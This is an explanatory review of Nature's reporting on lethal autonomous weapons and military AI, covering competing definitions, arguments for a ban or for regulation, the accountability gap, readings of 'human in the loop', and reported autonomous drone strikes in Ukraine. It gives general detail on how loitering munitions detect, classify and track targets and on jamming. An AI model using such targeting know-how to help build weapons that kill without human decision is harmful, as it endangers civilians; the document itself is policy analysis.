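# Nature's reporting on lethal autonomous weapons and military AI

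## What Nature has published on AI weapons, and what counts as one

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Nature has covered such weapons, and military uses of artificial intelligence more widely, for about a decade. Its central piece on the subject is *Lethal AI weapons are here*, a news feature by the science journalist David Adam, which appeared online on 23 April 2024 and in print that May (volume 629, pages 521–523). Nature charges for access to its copy, but Scientific American reproduced the text with permission as *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What's Next?*

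In the feature, Adam asks how anyone can control weapons that armies already use. It opens with drones that flew more than 1,000 kilometres into Russia to hit oil and gas sites, probably with AI helping to direct them. Adam then covers the slow UN talks, the lack of an agreed definition, the military advantages of AI, proposed ethical limits, and the difficulty of checking whether states obey a ban. Most of the arguments come from four researchers: Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns against AI weapons; Bonnie Docherty, a human rights lawyer at Harvard Law School; Zak Kallenborn, a security analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank; and Lucy Suchman, a sociologist at Lancaster University who studies how people and machines interact. Adam also reports the argument in favour of AI-assisted weapons, that they might be more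 accurate and so kill fewer civilians, but doesn't attribute it to a named researcher.

Nature's other pieces are of several kinds. A news story or an interview reports what other people think, and a comment gives its author's opinion. Only an editorial speaks for the journal. In date order, the main ones are:

- May 2015, comment. In *Robotics* (2015), four researchers set out their concerns about the risks of intelligent machines to society, and ways to reduce them.
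- April 2018, editorial. Nature's *Military work threatens science* (2018) was about universities. Almost 60 AI and robotics researchers had threatened to boycott a South Korean institute, KAIST, over a new centre for defence AI, and withdrew the threat when its president promised not to develop lethal weapons. The journal accepted that military money would keep reaching universities, and asked researchers who take it to stay transparent and to keep to humane applications.
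- 2023, invited comment. Russell wrote "AI weapons: Russia's war in Ukraine shows why the world must enact a ban" (volume 614, pages 620–623). The ban would cover AI weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, according to Okaiyeto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a global convention on AI warfare*.
- July 2025, editorial and news. Nature's *AI and misinformation are supercharging the risk of nuclear war* (2025) ran in the same issue as a news piece on the subject, Witze's *How to avoid nuclear war in an era of AI and misinformation* (2025).
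- October 2025, interview. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, questioned Nehal Bhuta, a professor of international law at the University of Edinburgh, who prefers regulation to a ban.
- March 2026, news. Nicola Jones reported on AI in the Iran war (volume 651, pages 278–279). In a blog post about the story, *What does "any lawful use" of AI in war mean?* (2026), Jones remarked that agreement is hard partly because fully autonomous lethal weapons are tricky to define.
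- March 2026, editorial. The position of Nature's *Stop the use of AI in war until laws can be agreed* (volume 651, page 282) is in its title.

Russell called for a ban on AI weapons, while Nature called for a halt until there are laws. Nature's sister journals are also separate from Nature. For example, Nature Machine Intelligence published Davidovic's *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025), a comment on kinds of human control.

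### The basic terms

Diplomats at the UN talks call autonomous weapons that can kill people lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS (Adam writes "LAWs"). Adam notes that such weapons can work without AI, though AI adds speed, specificity and the ability to evade defences. Much military AI is not a weapon. Decision-support systems, for example, are software that gathers intelligence and suggests targets to people, who decide whether to strike. Adam gives this use one sentence, on media reports that Israel used AI to compile a database of tens of thousands of suspected militants. The Israeli military replied that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives.

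An ordinary remote-controlled drone is not autonomous either, because an operator steers it over a radio link. The enemy can block, or jam, that link or trace it to the operator and attack. Much of the military appeal of autonomy comes from this weakness, since a drone that needs no link keeps working despite jamming. The standard example is the loitering munition, a drone that carries explosive, circles an area until it finds a target, and destroys itself in the attack.

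"Human in the loop" is the principle that a person must take part in each decision to attack. Researchers and soldiers both endorse it, but they can mean very different things by it. Suchman and many others take it to mean that someone visually verifies the target before authorizing the strike, and can call the strike off if, say, civilians enter the area. It could also mean that someone programs in a description of the target, launches the weapon and does nothing more ("fire-and-forget"). Meaningful human control is a stricter standard, under which the person has the information, time and power to judge and stop an attack.

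The law of war, or international humanitarian law, already covers all of these weapons. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. But Bhuta told Fleming that no legal framework deals specifically with autonomy or AI in weapons. Lawyers also worry about an accountability gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty in force since 1983, whose members decide by consensus.

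### Autonomous weapons before AI

Weapons that fit the definition existed long before the debate about them. Fleming cites the Mark 24 "Fido", an American anti-submarine torpedo that used microphones to home in on its target, which the US Navy first used against German U-boats in 1943. Adam adds heat-seeking missiles and the radar-guided systems that defend ships from fast incoming targets. Fleming calls the early systems "first-wave". Engineers designed them for narrow scenarios and programmed them to respond to particular signals, such as the radio emissions of a specific target. Over the past ten years, developers have produced weapons that use AI to navigate, identify targets and destroy them with little or no human intervention. There were rumours that autonomous munitions killed fighters in Libya in 2020, and Adam treats the war in Ukraine as the point when observers accepted that AI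 drones were in use.

Adam traces the history back further still, to the pressure-triggered landmines of the US Civil War, but notes that this depends on how one defines autonomy. The study behind the feature's passage on definitions, Taddeo and Blanchard's *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), excludes landmines. On their account a mine is automatic, not autonomous, because a footstep causes the explosion and the device pursues no goal. To count as autonomous, a system must be able to change its own internal states, in pursuit of a goal, without another agent directly intervening. Both software that follows fixed rules and software that learns can meet this condition.

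### Twelve definitions

Taddeo and Blanchard collected 12 official definitions, most from between 2012 and 2020, from individual states, NATO and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Four themes recur (autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control, and the purpose of the weapon), but the states and organizations stressed different ones. Only the French and Chinese texts mention learning. France wrote in its 2016 definition that these weapons "do not currently exist". Israel rejected the idea of self-activating machines, saying they belong in science-fiction movies. Adam quotes that remark but leaves out Israel's accompanying point that humans always make the decision, so nobody should describe a weapon as "deciding" anything.

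According to Adam, Germany's definition of autonomous weapons requires "self-awareness", and Russell jokes that such a weapon would have to wake up in the morning and choose to attack Russia by itself. But the German text of 2020 that Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce has no such requirement. Adam names no document for the phrase, which may come from another German statement. Either way, Russell's objection to the idea is sound. Russell (2022) compares the weapon to a chess program, which soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before and still calculates which enemy piece to take. A weapon can select and engage a target through the same sort of calculation, without self-awareness.

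### One drone, several answers

The loitering munition that Adam describes shows how much the wording of a definition matters. It can be the size of a model aircraft, costs about $50,000 and carries a few kilograms of explosive up to 50 kilometres. On-board sensors pick up optical, infrared or radio signals, and software compares the readings with stored profiles of tanks, armoured vehicles, radar systems or human beings. If a crew loads the profile of a tank, launches the drone towards a stretch of the front and sends no further commands, the drone circles until the software finds a match, then dives. The table applies the definitions in Taddeo and Blanchard to this example.

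| Definition | Main condition | Is the drone autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, 2012 | Can select and engage targets, once activated, without further human intervention | Yes |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2018 | Can understand "higher-level intent and direction" | No |
| China, position paper at the UN talks, 2018 | Has five features, including indiscriminate effect and the ability to evolve | No |
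| Chinese army, 2011 | Uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically | Yes |
| Germany, 2020 | Completely excludes humans from decisions about its employment | Probably not |

The American answer is straightforward, since the crew's last act was the launch. An abort button would not change it: the US text expressly includes weapons that a human supervisor can override. (The Pentagon updated the underlying directive in January 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, but press reports still quote this wording.)

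Britain's definition requires an autonomous system to understand what a commander wants, which excludes the drone because it only matches a heat signature to a stored profile. An earlier British text, from 2016, states more bluntly that an autonomous system would not merely follow a pattern of rules within set parameters, and this drone does only that. Britain has since adopted NATO's looser definition as well, without withdrawing its own.

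China's 2018 list of five features is the most demanding. The drone has two of them, because it is lethal and operates without human control after launch. A third, that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, depends on whether the crew kept a radio link. The drone clearly lacks the other two. It does not kill "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets", because the software waits for a tank, and it does not learn or expand its own functions. The law of war already forbids armies to use weapons that strike regardless of target, so a ban on weapons with all five features would prohibit almost nothing that is now legal.

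Under Germany's definition, whether this drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what "employment" means. On the natural reading, people are still involved in the decision, because they chose to launch the drone, where to send it and what it should hit. If "employment" means each individual strike, they are not involved, and the drone counts.

### What a state gains from a demanding definition

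A government that defines autonomous weapons narrowly enough can renounce them and still build weapons that others would call autonomous. Britain, the clearest case, has said it has "no plans to develop or acquire such weapons". Taddeo and Blanchard cite the campaign group Article 36, which responded that such a statement can look progressive without constraining anything. Russell made the same point in evidence to the UK Parliament, saying that Britain defines the term much more narrowly than the rest of the world does, so its promise rules out very little. He also recalled that when AI researchers asked the government in 2016 to consider a ban, Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, replied that fully autonomous systems did not yet exist and that it was too soon to ban something "we simply cannot define". China has similarly supported a ban on the use of autonomous weapons while defining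 autonomy so narrowly that the ban would not cover less autonomous systems.

This need not be bad faith, because a low bar creates real problems. According to an essay in The Conversation, many weapons already in service meet the US definition, including Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, which can engage targets without human supervision and which most governments tolerate. A ban on everything that definition covers would include those defences. Norway tried to avoid the problem by exempting highly automatic weapons that operate within tight limits of space and time. The Red Cross prefers to keep existing weapons inside the definition, so that it is possible to study what makes some of them acceptable. Governments still fear that a broad definition would restrict their armies' freedom of action, according to Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*.

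The American definition also covers very different machines. The 1943 torpedo arguably meets it just as well as the AI drone does. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) therefore proposes a separate category, "AI-LAWS", for weapons whose use of modern AI creates risks of its own. Taddeo and Blanchard consider the US and Red Cross definitions the most comprehensive of the 12, but object that neither mentions the ability to adapt, which makes a learning weapon hard to predict.

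Their own solution is to treat autonomy and control as separate questions. Their definition counts the loitering munition as autonomous whether or not someone can call it back, and leaves for later how much control the law should require. This seems right, and it might also let a state admit that a weapon is autonomous without conceding that it should be illegal.

Docherty, who had a key role in negotiating the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, doubts that the definition has to come first. In disarmament law, she told Adam, negotiators "often do the definition last". A working definition is usually enough to start, and can soften initial objections from countries that oppose action. Hayadan, by contrast, thinks it is hard to begin serious discussion of regulation without an agreed definition.

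The record of the CCW talks mostly supports Docherty on how to start. In 2014 many delegations thought a definition premature, but they already named the capacity to select and engage a target without human intervention as a key element. By 2019 the group had agreed that autonomy in identifying, selecting or engaging targets was among the essential characteristics of these weapons, which is close to the American wording. Finishing is harder, because a binding ban must either include or exclude loitering munitions. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) cites the UN disarmament office as saying that there was still no commonly agreed definition in June 2026.

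## What the researchers quoted by Nature want

Russell and Docherty both want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons. Russell fears that anyone could buy them by the thousand, and Docherty fears that nobody would be held responsible for the people they kill. Bhuta expects a ban to fail and prefers rules on how states develop and use the weapons. Suchman asks what a person has to do before a strike counts as a human decision.

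### Russell's case for a ban

Russell thinks engineers have little left to invent. A machine that finds and kills a person is much easier to build than a self-driving car, he told Adam: "It's a graduate-student project." A car has to cope safely with almost anything it meets on the road. Armies would accept a weapon that works 80% of the time, as Russell wrote in his 2022 essay, and could send three if one wasn't enough. (If the failures are independent, at least one of the three works 99.2% of the time.)

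The essay then describes a scenario that Russell admits is speculative. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish carries three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container holds a million of them. The quadcopters don't need individual operators, so a small group could launch them all at once and choose the victims by description, such as every male between 12 and 60 in a city. In June 2023 Russell told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that each quadcopter might cost as little as a landmine, about £6.

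Russell aims this argument at governments' self-interest, and his precedent is biological weapons. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that such weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread. President Nixon became convinced that they would make the United States less secure, and renounced them in 1969. Russell now thinks campaigners made a strategic mistake by concentrating on weapons hitting civilians by accident. Better software might fix that problem, but it would also make swarms more dangerous.

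One objection is that the software will spread even if a treaty bans it. Russell conceded this to the Lords, and said the ban should apply to physical weapons and above all to their mass production. A group like Islamic State could still convert civilian drones by hand, but at that scale it would gain little from autonomy, because human pilots would do the job better. This is a fair answer about terrorists, but a weaker one about a state that already mass-produces remote-controlled drones, because a software update could make them autonomous.

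### The firing circuit

Russell's proposal about the firing circuit addresses this case. Adam's feature describes it briefly, saying there should be "no communication between the on-board computing and the firing circuit", so that only a remote operator can fire. The Lords evidence presents it as a design rule for piloted drones. A physical break, or air gap, would separate the computer from the circuit that drops the grenade or launches the missile, and no software change could bridge it. Russell would also have inspectors compare the number of piloted drones with the number of piloting stations.

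Under the rule, the computer could fly the drone, hold it steady, and pick out possible targets to show the operator, but it could not fire. The operator's command has to arrive by radio, so the weapon would still be vulnerable to jamming, and an army that accepted the rule would give up the main advantage of autonomy.

The rule also fits some weapons better than others. Russell's examples are a dropped grenade and a launched missile. If a loitering munition explodes on impact, its computer needs no access to the firing circuit. Once someone has armed the warhead, the computer only has to steer the munition into the target. To cover such drones, a treaty would need a further condition, such as requiring the operator to see the target before arming the warhead.

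Russell's proposed ban leaves out anti-missile systems, which he regards as autonomous but not lethal, and he treats submarines and fighter aircraft as a separate argument. In late 2019 he joined a small group of supporters and opponents of a ban at the Boston home of Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They considered a compromise that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons, modelled on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Such a limit would rule out the swarms but let the major powers keep their autonomous tanks and submarines. Russell thinks it would be better than nothing, but it would mean conceding that machines may decide whom to kill, and manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons.

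### The editorial's call for a halt

Nature's editorial of March 2026 called for a halt that is broader than Russell's ban but would last only until states agree on laws. Taken literally, the halt covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Okaiyeto and colleagues endorsed the call a month later in an agricultural engineering journal. They worried about relying on technology companies, which can rewrite their policies on military use, negotiate exemptions or give in to government pressure. The five work on subjects such as food drying and agricultural markets, so their support is better evidence of how far the editorial reached than of what experts think.

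Their own plan would prohibit only autonomous weapons that are inherently unpredictable, that people cannot sufficiently understand, or that target human beings directly. Other AI-enabled weapons would remain legal under strict limits. They call this approach "more realistic than trying to ban every military use of AI", and it probably is, because a general halt would depend on armies giving up tools in the middle of a war, before any law obliged them to.

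### Docherty and the accountability gap

Docherty told Adam that "you can't hold the weapon system itself accountable", and that it would be legally difficult, and arguably unfair, to blame the operator for what the system did on its own. She had already made the full argument as lead author of *Mind the Gap* (2015), a joint report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. *Mind the Gap* explains that a war crime requires both a forbidden act (such as attacking civilians) and a guilty state of mind, then considers each possible defendant.

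The machine can carry out the act, but it has no intentions. International courts generally try only humans, and punishing a machine would neither deter it nor give the victims any sense of justice.

The operator is guilty if he or she launched the weapon to kill civilians. If the weapon attacks civilians in a way the operator did not foresee, the operator did not have that intent.

The doctrine that applies to the commander is command responsibility, which makes superiors liable if they knew or had reason to know of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Each part of this is hard to apply to an autonomous weapon. The machine has no guilty mind, so legally it has committed no crime. The commander may not understand the software well enough to predict what it will do. The attack may happen too fast to stop, or after the radio link has failed, and the commander cannot punish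 a machine afterwards.

The programmer and the manufacturer will seldom have intended or even foreseen the attack. Victims could sue for damages instead, but in the United States the armed forces are immune from suits over wartime combat, and contractors who build to the government's specifications are usually immune too. A no-fault scheme could compensate the victims, but it would not hold anyone responsible.

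The gap concerns individuals, and Human Rights Watch accepts that it would be relatively easy to hold the state that used the weapon responsible. *War torts* (Crootof, 2016) builds on this, arguing that nobody should face criminal charges without a wilful human act, so the state should be liable for the harm. Docherty answers that compensation alone does not deter or condemn. She prefers a ban to regulation because rules that permit some uses also permit the cases in which the gap arises. Armies may also go beyond the permitted uses. Even generally responsible armies fired cluster munitions into populated areas, although defenders of the weapons used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert.

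The main objection is that the accountability gap existed before autonomous weapons. Human soldiers also kill civilians by honest mistake, and the law does not treat that as a crime. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, therefore argues that the gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that the existing situation is bad and therefore a poor standard for comparison. Errors build up along a chain of programmers, data labellers, analysts and commanders, and Bo wants the law of war crimes to deal with the whole chain.

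Russell's evidence to the Lords suggests another limit. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers has deliberately chosen to use an indiscriminate weapon. So the gap should be widest for weapons that usually work, whose rare failures nobody has reason to expect.

A Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows how responsibility can be divided. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that AI guided a group of drones, beyond their operators' control, towards fuel canisters near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets, which was a human decision, was probably a war crime. Docherty's gap concerns the error in the flight path, which nobody chose. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*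 (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) cites the same deaths in calling for rules that reach beyond individual human intent.

### Bhuta's case for regulation

Bhuta also expects responsibility to be spread so widely that investigators struggle to identify who is to blame. He told Fleming that operators might lack the training to know when to ignore a system's recommendation, and that they might also develop automation bias, an unwillingness to question an advanced machine. If a system acquires its targets in a biased way, the responsibility lies somewhere between its developer and the officials who authorized it.

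Bhuta adds a worry, not discussed in Adam's feature, that armies have a reason to collect data ever more intrusively. To be effective, these systems need masses of biometric information, voice calls, e-mails and records of people's movements. A ban on autonomous weapons would not remove that reason, because software that only suggests targets needs the same kind of data. Bo notes that a targeting system can treat someone as a combatant for regularly changing phone number, in combination with other signs.

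Bhuta objects to a ban because international law depends on the consent of states, some of which would refuse, and because changing technology might soon make the ban ineffective even among those that accepted it.

The objection about consent also applies to binding regulation, because states can refuse rules as well as bans. Bhuta says that the current US administration rejects constraints on developing lethal capabilities. But regulation would restrict states less than a ban, so more of them might accept it. Bhuta points to the many countries that still want global rules, and to China's official support for a "human-centred approach". Human Rights Watch instead expects a ban to create a stigma strong enough to influence even states that never joined. Russell also believes that the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. A long list of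 permitted uses would not have that effect. The disagreement is about how governments behave, and the principle of consent does not settle it.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised the objection about technology at the UN talks. Its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) argues that it makes little sense to ban weapons because of what machines cannot do today, since machines improve. This is a strong objection to a ban sought only because the weapons misidentify civilians. It does not weaken Russell's case, since better machines would make the swarm he describes worse. A ban on selecting and attacking targets without further human action would also not go out of date quickly, while detailed rules on sensors or testing would need revision much sooner.

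The two camps are closer than you would expect from their labels. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, complains that a "ban or bust" mentality has obscured the range of options that governments are weighing. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes one of these options, a treaty, in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use for the rest. It would give Russell most of what he asks for by outlawing the small anti-personnel weapons, and it would give Bhuta a framework of rules for everything else.

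### The case for the weapons

Adam names nobody who thinks autonomous weapons could spare lives, but Heller has defended that view at length. Heller (2023) argued that critics compare the machine with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons clearly and feels no panic. Psychologists have found that bias, fear and fatigue badly distort people's decisions, above all in dangerous and uncertain situations such as combat. Heller therefore expects autonomous weapons to eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do.

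Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, turns this into a test. An army may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the weapon can follow the law at least as well as human soldiers, and the state that wants to use it must prove this. He thinks weapons might pass soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a city. He thinks the law makes the test easier to pass because it relies mostly on visible signs. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and raising his hands counts as surrender. But Heller accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

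Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, argues that using the weapons could even be a duty. Kahn imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position and has only one company of soldiers, who would probably attack civilians. The officer also has an autonomous weapon that reliably tells civilians from fighters. Kahn thinks the officer may use the weapon, and must use it if taking the position would also prevent large-scale atrocities. Some critics object that letting a machine decide to kill people treats them like vermin. Kahn grants that this may show contempt for enemy fighters, but thinks protecting civilians matters more. The example depends on technology that Kahn calls futuristic.

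Bo doubts that the comparison with soldiers is possible. States have not agreed what error rate would be acceptable, and good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Judging whether an attack is proportionate also takes more than recognizing objects. Heller answers that telling a pickup truck from a tank is the same task for a person and a machine, and that people often get it wrong. He seems right about trucks and tanks, but his argument is harder to apply to proportionality, because an attacker has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain and can't determine the answer from what is visible.

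Russell has a different reply. Even if the machines were more accurate, armies might use them more often, against different targets and in murkier situations. A weapon that halves the civilian deaths per attack but leads an army to attack three times as often raises total civilian deaths by half. Heller's test compares a weapon with soldiers in one situation at a time, so it does not count the extra attacks.

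The unnamed advocates Adam cites also say the weapons would protect soldiers. Russell calls this the "sole ownership fallacy", because the weapons keep one side's soldiers out of danger only while the other side has none. Kallenborn likewise told Adam that the strategic advantage is unclear if both sides have the weapons.

Blanchard gives some support to the idea that autonomous weapons could help weaker states, noting that cheap, expendable weapons can make up for a shortage of front-line troops, as in Ukraine. But when Russell presented the case against autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2015, the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela were enthusiastic, while the Americans and British were displeased. At least some militarily weaker governments apparently expected the weapons to be used against them.

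### Three readings of "human in the loop"

Adam's feature contains three accounts of what the person in the loop might do. They differ most when something changes after launch.

| Reading | What the person does | If civilians enter the area | If the enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking each target by eye | Looks at the target, then authorizes the strike | The person can call off the strike | No strike |
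| Setting a target description ("fire-and-forget") | Programs the description, then launches | The person can do nothing | The attack goes ahead |
| Switching autonomy on or off | Chooses a mode, and can change it | The person must notice and intervene in time | The attack goes ahead if autonomy is on |

Suchman rejects an off switch as a compromise, telling Adam that "requiring a human to disable an autonomous function does not constitute meaningful control." Her briefing paper for the UN talks, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), helps to explain why. Soldiers follow rules, but someone always has to interpret a military rule in the particular situation, and rules in software don't work that way. A person with only an off switch may never make that judgement about the target. The machine attacks unless the person spots a problem and reacts in time,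 and automation bias makes them less likely to do so.

The same objection applies to fire-and-forget, because the person makes the judgement before anyone knows who will be near the target. A description of a fuel canister, as in Zaporizhzhia, doesn't cover the people running past it.

Checking by eye can also become a formality. Roff and Moyes argue in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* that someone who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. Russell's air gap would guarantee that a person presses the button, but not that the person thinks first. Bo quotes a source who told +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, that he spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing. The targets came from Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants, and he was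 mainly checking that each was male. For this reason, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute would replace the standard of meaningful human control with "meaningful human deliberation", according to an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

Suchman does not think that a better checking procedure would make AI warfare acceptable. Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* disputes American claims that counterterrorism strikes are precise, including strikes by drones that people piloted remotely. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, Suchman proposes moving money from military AI to de-escalation, negotiated settlements and eventually demilitarization.

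Even so, she told Adam that ethicists are more comfortable with the autonomous systems that defend ships from incoming missiles. These systems fire at missiles instead of people, and the signal from a fast incoming missile is hard to mistake for anything else. They also require much less interpretation, because there is no need to judge whether a target is surrendering or is a civilian.

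## How autonomous the weapons in use are, and how well they work

A loitering munition has to recognize a target before it can attack. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Kallenborn's think tank, CSIS, published in March 2025, divides this into three steps. The software first scans an area with a camera or another sensor to detect objects of interest. It then classifies an object, for example as a vehicle, a person or a building. Finally, it tracks the object, updating its position and predicting where it will move. If the object matches a stored target profile, the munition dives at it.

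On many drones with this software, a person must still approve the target before the drone dives, so the software alone does not make a weapon autonomous. The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a computer and camera the size of a bar of soap that manufacturers can fit to almost any strike drone. According to CSIS, it recognizes infantry, civilian cars, trucks and tanks, locks on to them from a kilometre away, and guides the drone to within about 90 centimetres of the target, even if the target is moving at 64 kilometres per hour.

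Adam's price for such a weapon, about $50,000, is right for the Lancet, a widely used Russian model, but much cheaper drones now outnumber it. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes the Molniya, a Russian drone made of foam and plywood. The first version reportedly cost about $300, and one with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones, which can fly up to 80 kilometres, and about 400 Lancets.

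### What jamming explains

The American company Skydio learned in 2022 that Russian jamming cut the communications and range of its older drone, the X2, which used fixed radio frequencies. Autonomy makes drones less vulnerable to jamming, but an army can automate several different parts of a drone's work, and these are easy to confuse.

| What the software does | What people still choose | Example |
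|---|---|---|
| Flies to a place without radio or satellite signals | The place, and what to attack there | Drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored images |
| Locks on to a target and follows it | The individual target | Mass-produced Molniya drones |
| Chooses the target | The area or the type of target | Ten Ukrainian drones in a test near Bakhmut |

Jamming is a strong reason to automate the flight and the final approach. When a Molniya operator marks a target on the video, the drone's computer tracks that patch of the image by its contrast and movement, and continues the attack if the link fails. According to Bondar, the software does not classify the object, so it cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. An operator can also steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to jamming, but the cable's weight reduces the payload and flying time.

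Jamming is a weaker reason to let software choose the target. An army needs software to do that only if the link fails before anyone has seen the target, or if the army has too few pilots. The shortage of people may matter as much as jamming. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that their central aim was to take soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has many more.

### What the war in Ukraine shows

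Russell told Adam in 2024 that it was "pretty well accepted" that Ukraine had "already moved to fully autonomous weapons" because jamming was so effective. Adam also quoted a Ukrainian commander, Yaroslav Honchar, as saying that the country "already conducts fully robotic operations, without human intervention". Later evidence suggests that Russell's statement was premature.

After dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, CSIS concluded in March 2025 that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". It defined autonomy as a system's ability to pursue goals with little supervision in unpredictable conditions. A drone could select and attack a target by itself without meeting that definition. But CSIS found that drones typically did not handle the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking targets, and that people still decided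 whether to attack.

Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and Ukrainians often used "autonomous" for anything unmanned. Honchar may have been speaking just as loosely. In the first fully unmanned operation, in December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely. Drones with AI of any kind were also still rare. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

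Bhuta made a stronger claim in October 2025, when he told Fleming in a Nature interview that the drones Ukraine deployed that June had "used machine learning to select, identify and strike targets deep within Russia". He gave no source, and added that the drones acted on preprogrammed instructions, which could mean that people had already chosen the targets and the software only recognized them. Later evidence fits this reading better. Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, described a drone that chooses its own targets without a radio link. Fedorov said Ukraine had tested it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Bhuta's claim is therefore best treated as unconfirmed.

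### The test near Bakhmut

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), published on 10 June, gave the first detailed public account of drones choosing to attack people in this war. A senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry said the test took place two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it around mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Adam's feature came out in April 2024, probably before the test, so Russell probably did not have the test in mind.

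Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) recounts what Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, told New Scientist. He said the Ukrainians sent ten quadcopters to the front line in "Terminator mode", in which the drones search an area and attack whatever they find. The operators had no link to the drones and saw no video. Afterwards they sent piloted drones to inspect the area, and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

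Almost all the evidence comes from Kokhanovskyy himself. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially fields no such weapons, according to Small Wars Journal. The German broadcaster ntv's report, *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), presented the deaths as an arms producer's claim. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in making drones seem impressive, but he also had reasons to keep quiet, since Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people. Officials at the same event said the government was discussing with companies whether to relax that rule.

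Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the killings at Bakhmut "probably" the first by autonomous drones. "Probably" is needed because of the rumours from Libya in 2020, and "autonomous" also needs qualifying because of the homing torpedoes of 1943. The Bakhmut case is new because someone on the side that used AI drones has said openly that the drones killed people no human had selected.

The test provides little evidence of how well such drones work. The drones were supposed to hit everything in the area, so they did not have to tell a soldier from a civilian, and nobody watched the attack. One academic who commented to New Scientist inferred that the Ukrainians must have learned from the test that drones are more effective with people in the loop. That would explain why Ukraine treated the test as a one-off, but the ban would also explain it.

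### What investigators found in Zaporizhzhia

Outsiders usually find it hard to tell whether a person or software chose a target. ZALA Aero says its Lancet drone destroyed a fast Ukrainian naval drone, apparently with AI guiding the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage told Bondar that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. The Hornet, a drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply convoys, can reportedly identify targets automatically. But when journalists asked what the AI did in its strikes, the maker declined to comment and the Ukrainian army did not reply, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

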